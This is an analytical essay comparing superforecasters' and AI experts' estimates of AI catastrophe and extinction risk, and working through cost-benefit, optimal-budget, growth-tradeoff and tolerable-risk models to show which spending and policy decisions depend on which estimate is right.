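In the collaboration, how much the two groups disagreed about the arrival of advanced AI again depended on the definition. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88%. Disagreement about whether AI of that kind will arrive by 2100 therefore explains none of the 167-fold ratio. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics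 cited robotics, slow adoption and a long tail of jobs that would still need people.

The groups also disagreed about economic growth. Sceptics gave a 2% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, compared with 43% among concerned participants. If it did, the median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would be 0.5% among sceptics and 26% among concerned participants. The ratio between the estimates would fall from 250 to 52, but the gap in percentage points would grow slightly. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four expected no effect. Some reasoned that an AI capable of producing so much growth must be fairly controllable.

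### Newer forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Superforecasters and experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, barely differ on whether and when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups gave a median 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

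LEAP superforecasters have also moved closer to LEAP experts on how much AI will change society. The institute asked both groups to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. The difference roughly halved in nine months. If superforecasters still consider AI extinction much less likely than experts do, the idea that they expect slower progress is now a poor explanation.

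The next survey, LEAP's Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about harm directly. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%.

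The eight-point difference between 62% and 70% is three times the XPT's 2.62-point gap, yet hardly anyone would call it a fundamental disagreement. In log-odds it is 0.36, about a sixth of the XPT gap. The events also differ greatly in severity. At today's population, an AI catastrophe would have to kill at least 800 million people, 16 million times the threshold of 50 deaths. A superforecaster can, without contradiction, expect a lethal cyberattack or infrastructure failure and still think extinction very unlikely.

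Wave 9 also returned to AI catastrophe, with the same threshold as the XPT. This time forecasters gave estimates for two different worlds, one where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and another where it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Percentage-point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 | 12.5 |
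| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 |

The institute's summary of the wave doesn't include superforecasters' median forecasts for catastrophe, so we can't tell from it whether the gap has narrowed since 2022, when the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts.

Even so, the experts' median rises from 2% under slow progress to 10% under rapid progress, a difference nearly as large as the one between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT. The XPT gap might partly reflect different assumptions about speed, if the superforecasters of 2022 were picturing slow progress and the AI experts rapid progress. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a sixfold ratio remained in the post-tournament survey when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

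The slow-progress scenario in these questions may also be faster than it sounds. The institute describes it as a world where AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, but a critic of LEAP's scenarios argued in November 2025 that the full description amounts to AGI or something close to it by 2030. If so, the experts' 2% estimate doesn't apply to a world where AI stalls, and the range of risk across all plausible rates of progress would be wider than the table suggests.

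We can roughly estimate what the experts would forecast without either assumption. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the average LEAP expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is between 3.8% and 7.8%. This calculation mixes averages with medians and a 2025 forecast with a 2026 one, so only the approximate size of the result is meaningful.

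The LEAP figure is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT in 2022, but the drop could easily be due to the change in panel membership, even if nobody who took part in 2022 has become less worried. The XPT figure came from a few dozen AI specialists after months of team discussion. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half of them came from economics or policy research.

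## How much spending each estimate would justify

A government can decide whether a safety measure is worth buying by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent on average. The measure passes if

probability of the disaster × share of the risk removed × value of the loss > cost.

Suppose a programme would remove 1% of the risk of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of harm. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 is 0.38%. If that is the chance of disaster, the programme is worth 0.0038 × 0.01 × $100 trillion, or $3.8 billion. At the AI experts' median of 3%, it is worth $30 billion. A government should pay $10 billion for the programme if it believes the AI experts but not if it believes the superforecasters. At that price, the programme's expected benefit equals its cost if the chance of disaster is 1%.

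### Valuing lives and discounting the future

US agencies put a dollar value on preventing deaths using the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death rather than to save a particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to find out what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Economists can ask them, or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million per life, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

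Agencies also discount future benefits, because money invested elsewhere would grow in the meantime and because people prefer benefits sooner. To find the present value of a benefit that arrives in t years, they divide it by (1 + discount rate)^t. For a benefit that arrives in 2100, valued as of the 2022 tournament, they would divide by about 10 at a rate of 3% a year and by about 196 at 7%.

### What one hundredth of the risk is worth

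Rose Hadshar applied these methods to the XPT forecasts in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* She presents this as a rough personal calculation whose workings she hasn't checked, but the main result is easy to reproduce.

Hadshar's projection implies about 395 million Americans in 2100, so a 0.38% chance that all of them die means 1.5 million expected deaths. Cutting that risk by one hundredth, to 0.3762%, prevents 15,000 of those deaths. Preventing them is worth $105 billion at $7 million each, or $10.5 billion after discounting from 2100 at 3% a year. She used only the superforecasters' median of 0.38% here. The AI experts' 3% would give a figure 7.9 times as large, about $83 billion.

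A measure that removes a hundredth of the risk is therefore justified on both estimates if it costs less than $10.5 billion, only on the AI experts' estimate if it costs between $10.5 billion and $83 billion, and on neither if it costs more. The average of the two estimates, 1.69%, would justify spending up to about $47 billion.

These limits depend heavily on how a government values and discounts lives:

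| Assumptions | Value at 0.38% | Value at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 3% discount rate | $10.5 billion | $83 billion |
| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $17.7 billion | $140 billion |
| $7 million per life, 2% discount rate | $22 billion | $177 billion |
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $0.5 billion | $4.2 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cuts the value by a factor of almost 20, which is a bigger change than switching from one group's median to the other's. An official who trusted the superforecasters and discounted at 3% would pay more than twice as much as one who trusted the AI experts and discounted at 7%. Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies have been told to run their analyses at both rates. Hadshar chose 3% because many economists and philosophers consider 7% too high.

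Her method also dates every death to 2100, which discounts the benefit as much as possible. The AI experts gave a 1.1% chance of AI extinction by 2050, and by the same method, removing a hundredth of that risk is worth about $125 billion. Oddly, this is more than the $83 billion for the whole period to 2100, which includes the years to 2050.

We can correct for this by dividing the risk into three periods (before 2030, 2030 to 2050, and 2050 to 2100) and assuming the deaths occur in the middle of each. With a constant population of 330 million, removing a hundredth of the risk in every period would be worth about $21 billion using the superforecasters' medians and $242 billion using the AI experts'. The ratio rises from 7.9 to nearly 12 because the experts placed a larger share of the risk before 2050, and discounting reduces the value of preventing earlier deaths less.

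All these figures count only Americans and leave out people who would never be born. Hadshar calculates that an actor who valued every life in the world at $7 million would pay $274.5 billion to remove a hundredth of a 0.38% risk. By the same method, removing a hundredth of a 3% risk would be worth about $2.2 trillion. She concedes that it isn't clear who this actor would be.

### How effective a measure has to be

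None of this shows that any measure could remove a hundredth of the risk. Nobody knows how much extinction risk a dollar removes or can run a trial to find out. Hadshar says her conclusion depends on whether there are cost-effective ways to reduce the risk, and she thinks there probably are.

The rule still works in reverse, to find how much a measure must reduce the risk to justify its cost. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, removing a hundredth of the risk would be worth $10.5 billion to the US, so removing all of it would be worth $1.05 trillion. On the AI experts' estimate of 3%, removing all of it would be worth $8.3 trillion. A $1 billion programme would break even if it removed about 1 part in 1,050 of the risk on the superforecasters' estimate, or 1 part in 8,300 on the experts'.

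Both targets would lower the probability of extinction by 0.00036 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 275,000. A programme that lowered it by 0.001 percentage points would be worth $2.8 billion whichever group was right.

Guesses about how much spending would reduce the risk are very rough. A commenter on Hadshar's post recalled someone suggesting that about $100 million could cut existential risk by around 0.01%. If that meant percentage points, the benefit to the US would be 275 times the cost. But the commenter said that other people's guesses had varied widely, and reported never having seen an actual grant based on this kind of calculation.

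### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They want to separate this conclusion from longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a priority. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject this premise. They also say the argument would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would not accept, such as cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk.

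The risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over a century, he gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent and each stays constant, the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least five billion people, is about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

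Their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of it would go to preventing pandemics, through vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors waterways for new pathogens. Research on AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion, about 3% of the $320 billion total for their listed items.

They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

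1. At least five-ninths of people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points.
2. In a population of 330 million, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, which exceeds the $400 billion cost.

About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans alive today. Counting only those years leaves a benefit of $517 billion, so the package still passes without any weight on future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. If the cut is that large, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. If each year of healthy life is instead valued at $100,000, a less generous measure, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion and the package barely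 passes.

The result depends on the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend that figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but it is a judgement of plausibility, not supported by any measurement. For pandemics, but not for AI, they can also argue from the historical record, which avoids this problem. Pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and preventing some of them would justify the cost of the pandemic measures even if nothing worse could ever happen.

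### The AI part of the package at each estimate

If the risk is spread evenly over time, Ord's 10% means about 1.05% per decade, compared with 0.39% for the XPT AI experts' median of 3% and 0.049% for the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If the superforecasters are right, AI measures alone could not cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points in a decade, because the whole risk for the decade is only about half that.

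Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of their 0.1-point reduction in risk comes from AI research. The package as a whole removes about 5.4% of the risk (0.1 ÷ 1.85), so we assume $10 billion of AI spending removes 5.4% of the AI extinction risk for the decade. The table below keeps their cautious figures of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate. The last two rows use the XPT forecasts for 2030 and 2050 to estimate the risk between 2025 and 2035, instead of spreading the 2100 medians evenly.

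| Timing of the risk | Group | Risk in the decade | Value of the AI measures | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even to 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.049% | $31 billion | 3.1 |
| Even to 2100 | AI experts | 0.39% | $247 billion | 25 |
| As forecast in the XPT | Superforecasters | 0.0076% | $4.8 billion | 0.5 |
| As forecast in the XPT | AI experts | 0.29% | $184 billion | 18 |

The AI research easily passes a cost-benefit test on the AI experts' estimate. On the superforecasters' estimate, it passes if the risk is spread evenly over time but fails if we use their own forecasts for the next few decades, which put almost all the danger after 2050. The more generous figures that Shulman and Thornley prefer raise the benefit in the failing case to about $60 billion, which is enough to pass.

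The table probably understates the benefit. It includes only extinction, whereas Shulman and Thornley also count an AI disaster that kills five billion people. It also leaves out any effect on risk after 2035, although a good method for controlling AI systems would presumably still work in 2060. If the $10 billion permanently removed a hundredth of the risk to 2100, Hadshar's figure of $10.5 billion implies that the spending would just pay for itself at a risk of 0.38%.

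### The best budget when returns diminish

A measure that passes a cost-benefit test is worth funding, but a government also has to decide how much to spend in total. The first few billion dollars would presumably fund the most promising work, and later billions would achieve less. In a simple model of these diminishing returns, spending s reduces the risk from p to pe^(−ks). A larger k means money is more effective, and spending 1/k removes 63% of the risk.

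If V is the value of the loss, the best budget minimises the expected loss plus the spending:

pVe^(−ks) + s.

The total stops falling when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

kpVe^(−ks) = 1, which gives s = ln(kpV) ÷ k.

If kpV is less than 1, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the best budget is zero. The AI experts' estimate therefore justifies some spending only if kV is above 33 (1 ÷ 0.03), and the superforecasters' estimate does so only if kV is above 263 (1 ÷ 0.0038).

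Hadshar's assumptions imply that V is about $275 trillion for the US, after discounting. The budgets for different levels of effectiveness are then:

| kV | Spending that removes 63% of the risk | Best budget at 0.38% | Best budget at 3% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $14 trillion | none | none | – |
| 100 | $2.8 trillion | none | $3 trillion | – |
| 1,000 | $275 billion | $370 billion | $940 billion | 2.5 |
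| 10,000 | $27.5 billion | $100 billion | $157 billion | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | $2.8 billion | $16 billion | $22 billion | 1.3 |

When kV is 10,000, an eightfold difference in the estimated risk raises the budget by a factor of only 1.6. Each halving of the risk costs the same amount in this model, so someone who believes the AI experts pays for about three more halvings, which bring the risk from 3% down to the superforecasters' 0.38%. From there, both budgets cover the same reduction, to a remaining risk of 1/(kV), or 0.01% here.

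The disagreement matters most when spending is not very effective at reducing the risk. With kV between 33 and 263, only the AI experts' estimate justifies any spending, possibly trillions of dollars. Over much of the table, effectiveness matters more than the choice of estimate. Between the last two rows, a tenfold increase in effectiveness reduces the best budget by a factor of six or seven, because the government can remove nearly all the risk cheaply.

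Choosing the wrong estimate can be costly even when the budgets are similar. With kV = 10,000 again, if the true risk is 3% and a government spends only the $100 billion justified at 0.38%, its total cost (spending plus expected loss) is about $133 billion higher than it could have been. If the true risk is 0.38% and it spends the $157 billion justified at 3%, the total is about $33 billion too high, about a quarter of the excess from underspending.

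The factor of 1.6 comes partly from the shape of the curve. If each halving instead cost twice as much as the one before, and the first cost $19 billion, as it does when kV is 10,000, the best budgets would be about $122 billion at 0.38% and $378 billion at 3%, a ratio of 3.1. Nobody has evidence to choose between these curves. With either one, the budgets differ by much less than the estimates do.

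### Jones's model of the whole economy

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, puts a curve of the same kind into a model of national spending. A typical person divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After a period of ten years, AI either causes extinction or does not. The risk with spending x is

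(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is the effectiveness of the money.

In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the average American's annual consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. He cites a precedent from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

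In Jones's model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years in the baseline. It rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%, and falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and to zero if the risk is 0.1%. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, and in 33% it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

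If the whole risk falls within the next ten years, his equation justifies spending 5.3% of GDP at the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% and about 27% at the experts' median of 3%. But the XPT forecasts run to 2100. Spreading the risk evenly over that period gives 0.049% and 0.39% for the decade, which would justify no spending and 5.6% of GDP, respectively.

These shares look too high given the value Jones places on life. He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. The baseline spending reduces the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000, assuming GDP per person of $85,000. The equation appears to compare the value of a person's remaining life with one year of reduced consumption, although consumption is reduced in all ten years.

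The baseline result reverses if the cost of spending is counted in all ten years and nothing else changes. The first dollar spent against a 1% risk then returns about 42 cents, and spending isn't worthwhile until the risk for the decade reaches about 2.4%. A risk of 3% within ten years would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year, and a risk of 0.38% would justify no spending. The justified amount would also be zero in more of the simulations.

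Spending on AI safety could still be a good investment, because the baseline assumes very poor returns. A year of US output is about $31 trillion, and Jones assumes that spending all of it would remove only a quarter of the total risk, or half of the risk that can be removed. If it removed 99% of the removable risk instead, the threshold would fall from 2.4% to about 0.36%, just below the superforecasters' median. The smooth curve also makes the first billion dollars hardly more effective than the thousandth billion, which seems unlikely for a young research field with many cheap projects still to fund. I would use the model to see how its result changes with risk and effectiveness, and put little weight on the percentages of GDP.

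### Current spending on AI safety

Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He thinks the risk justifies at least 1% of US GDP, which would be more than $310 billion a year.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list regularly updated by the charitable grants platform Manifund, gives the best recent picture of what donors spend. Its table totals about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because a few funders give through each other. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. It leaves out safety research that AI companies pay for themselves and most government spending.

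More than half of the expected total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Older comparisons are therefore badly out of date. Hadshar, for instance, cited Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Shulman and Thornley's AI research budget of up to $10 billion over a decade averages up to $1 billion a year, and private donors alone now expect to spend more than that.

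Governments spend much less on the public bodies for which figures are available. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an operating budget of $15 million and needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its assigned tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a fund of over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

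A year of funding at $84 million would pass Hadshar's test if it removed 1 part in 12,500 of the extinction risk, assuming that risk is 0.38%, or 1 part in 98,000 if it is 3%. The donors' $1.85 billion would have to remove 1 part in 570 at the lower estimate or 1 part in 4,500 at the higher one. These requirements seem modest, but we can't confirm that the spending meets them. Much of the money also serves other purposes, such as preventing misuse and protecting young people, so reducing extinction risk doesn't have to justify all of it.

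Spending on AI risk is much harder to justify for donors who could save lives in other ways. The commenter on Hadshar's post noted that the Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for roughly $5,000, which is 1,400 times less than the $7 million in her calculation. At $5,000 per life, removing a hundredth of the risk of AI extinction for everyone in the world is worth $196 million on the superforecasters' estimate and $1.5 billion on the AI experts'. To do as much good by this measure, the donations expected in 2026 would have to remove more than 9% of the whole risk to 2100 on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or about 1.2% on the experts' estimate of 3%. One year's grants might plausibly remove 1.2%, but 9% is a great deal to expect. Someone who also values the lives of future generations would set both requirements far lower.

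The value of additional money also depends on whether people are available to spend it well. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It is responding with larger budgets for salaries and computing, and with grants to start new organisations. If those shortages persist, suddenly raising spending to the levels in the models above would buy much less safety per dollar than current grants do, even if the AI experts are right about the risk.

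## Decisions that turn on which estimate is right

Many decisions about AI, unlike setting a budget, have only two options, such as whether to permit a system or whether to accept a risk. Each such decision has a break-even probability, the estimate of the risk at which acting to reduce it and not acting have equal expected value. People should act only if their estimate is above this probability. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% therefore lead to different choices only when the break-even probability is between them.

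Suppose the US could delay advanced AI by a year, at a cost of $310 billion in lost output, or 1% of GDP. Hadshar's assumptions put the loss from extinction at about $275 trillion. If the delay removed a tenth of the risk, it would break even at

$310 billion ÷ (0.1 × $275 trillion) = 1.1%.

The delay is worthwhile on the AI experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. If the delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 11%, which is above both estimates, so it would not be worthwhile on either. If it removed a third, the break-even probability would be 0.34%, which is below both estimates, so it would be worthwhile on both. In those two cases, the groups could agree about the delay despite their eightfold disagreement about the risk.

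A wrong choice costs more the further the true risk is from the break-even probability. With a break-even of 1.1%, rejecting the delay would give up a net benefit of $515 billion if the true risk were 3%, as the AI experts estimate, while accepting it would waste $205 billion if the true risk were 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate. For someone unsure which group to believe, accepting the delay has the higher expected value if they give the AI experts more than a 29% chance of being right.

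Nobody has counted how many real policies have a break-even probability between the two estimates. If these probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 100%, about 18% would fall between them.

### Accepting a risk for the sake of growth

Halting AI would mean giving up everything good it would have brought. In *The AI Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth.

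In his main model, adopting AI raises the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. A planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each year, counts death as zero and gives less weight to later years. The largest acceptable risk is

1 − (total well-being without AI ÷ total well-being with AI if humanity survives).

The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra consumption when they already have plenty. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so great wealth can justify a very dangerous gamble. If it is higher, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption of about $40,000. With a coefficient of 2, this puts the average American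 at six-sevenths of the ceiling, so even infinite consumption could make a year of life only a sixth better.

His largest acceptable risks are:

| What AI brings | Risk aversion about 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, with more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
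| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The choice between the two estimates changes the decision in only three of the table's twelve cases, all with a risk aversion of 3. In those three, a planner would adopt AI based on the superforecasters' estimate but refuse it based on the AI experts' estimate. In the other nine, the planner would adopt AI under either estimate.

The 2022 estimates are not quite comparable with these limits, because they cover futures in which advanced AI never arrives, while Jones's planner is about to adopt it. In the survey after the tournament, the median estimates of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070, were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. With those figures, the groups would disagree in the four cases where the limits are 1.9%, 2.6%, 3.1% and 4.9%. Both groups would refuse where the limit is 0.9%.

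Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and should accept larger risks. Under his equations, with a risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9% for someone with average American consumption, 10% for someone with half as much and 2.4% for someone with twice as much. Only the richest of the three would make a decision that depended on whether 0.38% or 3% was right.

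Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does, because the ceiling on well-being doesn't limit their value. Jones considers a population in which the same number of people are born every year and everyone lives to the same age. If we don't discount the future, doubling lifespans from 100 to 200 years would justify a risk of up to 50%. By the same reasoning, a 0.38% risk is worth taking if AI would lengthen a 100-year life by about four and a half months, and a 3% risk is worth taking if it would add a little over three years. The groups would disagree about adopting AI only if the gain were between those two amounts.

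The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that this could justify lower limits.

An earlier, simpler model in the same paper shows that a small disagreement about risk can matter more to a decision than a large one. In this model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, at a constant yearly risk of extinction. Since a year of life is worth six years' consumption, running AI at all is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7% (10% ÷ 6). With a risk aversion of 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner runs AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2%, the planner never starts, so doubling the estimated risk reverses the decision. The XPT estimates, spread evenly to 2100, are about 0.005% a year for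 superforecasters and 0.04% for AI experts. They differ eightfold, but the planner would start on either estimate because both are below 1.7%. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner would stop after about 57 years on the superforecasters' estimate and 36 on the AI experts'.

### Waiting for a safer system

Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, rather than adopt AI now or never adopt it. We can use his main model to calculate how much lower the risk would have to be. The figures below assume a one-year delay and a risk aversion of 2.

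| What AI brings | Cut needed if the risk is 0.38% | Cut needed if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | half of the risk | about a twentieth of the risk |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | no cut is enough | a fifth of the risk |

Whether to delay AI for a year of safety work is a more practical disagreement than whether to adopt AI at all. That year might plausibly remove a tenth of the risk. If AI brought only growth, the delay would be worthwhile at the experts' estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. If AI also halved the death rate, the delay would not be worthwhile at either estimate.

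An extension of Jones's model, posted online under the same main title, *The AI Dilemma*, also estimates the best length for a pause. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code had found only locally optimal answers, and the best pause is longer than zero under some assumptions.

### The much lower limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find far stricter limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that growth can accelerate dramatically only if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and government, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. A planner in their model chooses between 1.75% annual growth with humans in charge and much faster growth after a takeover. In the baseline, with 30% annual growth after the takeover, a 3% discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner should refuse the takeover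 if the chance of immediate extinction is above 0.28%. One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.

They repeat the calculation for growth rates from 5% to 40% and discount rates from 0.2% to 5%:

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% or more |
| 1 | 5.5% to 91% |
| 1.5 | 0.05% to 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.0001% to 0.0013% |

None of these limits is between 0.38% and 3%. With a risk aversion of 1 or less, both estimates favour going ahead, and with 1.5 or more, both favour refusing. For someone using this table, the decision therefore depends on how people value consumption rather than on which group was right.

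But the results for risk aversion of 1.5 and above are hard to accept. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive. We can work out from their table that present consumption must be about 47,000 times that minimum, which would make the minimum less than a dollar a year for an average American. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people today would then be within half a percent of the greatest well-being possible, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. If we keep the baseline growth and discount rates but use Jones's value of life, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%, and going ahead is the better choice under both XPT estimates.

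The paper also includes a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes", which reproduces the superforecasters' 0.38% from four invented probabilities. There is a 20% chance that AI capable of doing all economically valuable work arrives in time, and a 10% chance that it then takes over. After a takeover, there is a 10% chance that its goals are misaligned from the start. If they are not, there is a 10% chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Multiplying gives

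0.2 × 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.38%.

The baseline limit of 0.28% applies to a planner deciding whether to let AI take over. By that point, the scenario puts the chance of immediate extinction at 10%, so the planner would refuse by a wide margin. Comparing the limit with this 0.38% would wrongly suggest that superforecasters only narrowly oppose a takeover. But Growiec and Prettner chose the four probabilities as illustrations and warn readers not to attribute them to the forecasters. Another set could give the same 0.38% with a likely takeover and a very small chance of misalignment.

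Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to make a takeover completely safe. They use a risk aversion of 1 because higher values imply giving up nearly everything. With a 10% chance of immediate extinction and a 10% chance of later extinction, the planner would give up 94% of consumption every year, forever. Their formula gives 7.6% of consumption for an immediate risk of 0.38% and 46% for a risk of 3%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, which seems likely at either 0.38% or 3% if spending could buy complete safety. The formula doesn't show how much to pay for a small improvement in safety.

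### Limits on tolerable risk

Safety regulators often set a limit on risk instead of weighing it against growth. The UK Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as the most risk an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public.

If the risk of AI extinction is the same every year from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% means about 1 in 20,000 a year and the AI experts' estimate of 3% means about 1 in 2,600. The British limit corresponds to 0.78% over the whole period, so AI would be tolerable on the superforecasters' estimate but unacceptable on the AI experts'. A regulator who took a weighted average of the two would find the risk unacceptable if the AI experts' estimate had a weight of just over 15%.

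The Executive expects operators to keep reducing "tolerable" risks, those between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year, until the cost of further improvements would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The superforecasters' estimate is in that range. Under this rule, both groups' estimates call for safety measures, but only the AI experts' estimate would rule out the activity altogether.

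The assumption of a constant yearly rate hides when the limit would apply. Here are the yearly risks implied by the XPT medians for different dates:

| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

Even the AI experts' forecasts are within the limit until 2030. A regulator who considered only the current year's risk would have had no reason to intervene in 2022, although decisions made before 2030 might determine the risk in 2040.

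The danger could also be concentrated in a few years after advanced AI arrives. If all of the superforecasters' 0.38% fell within one decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be about 1 in 2,600, the same as the AI experts' constant rate. The superforecasters' estimate would exceed the limit if the danger lasted less than 38 years. We don't know in advance which years those would be, and a regulator who waited to find out could act too late.

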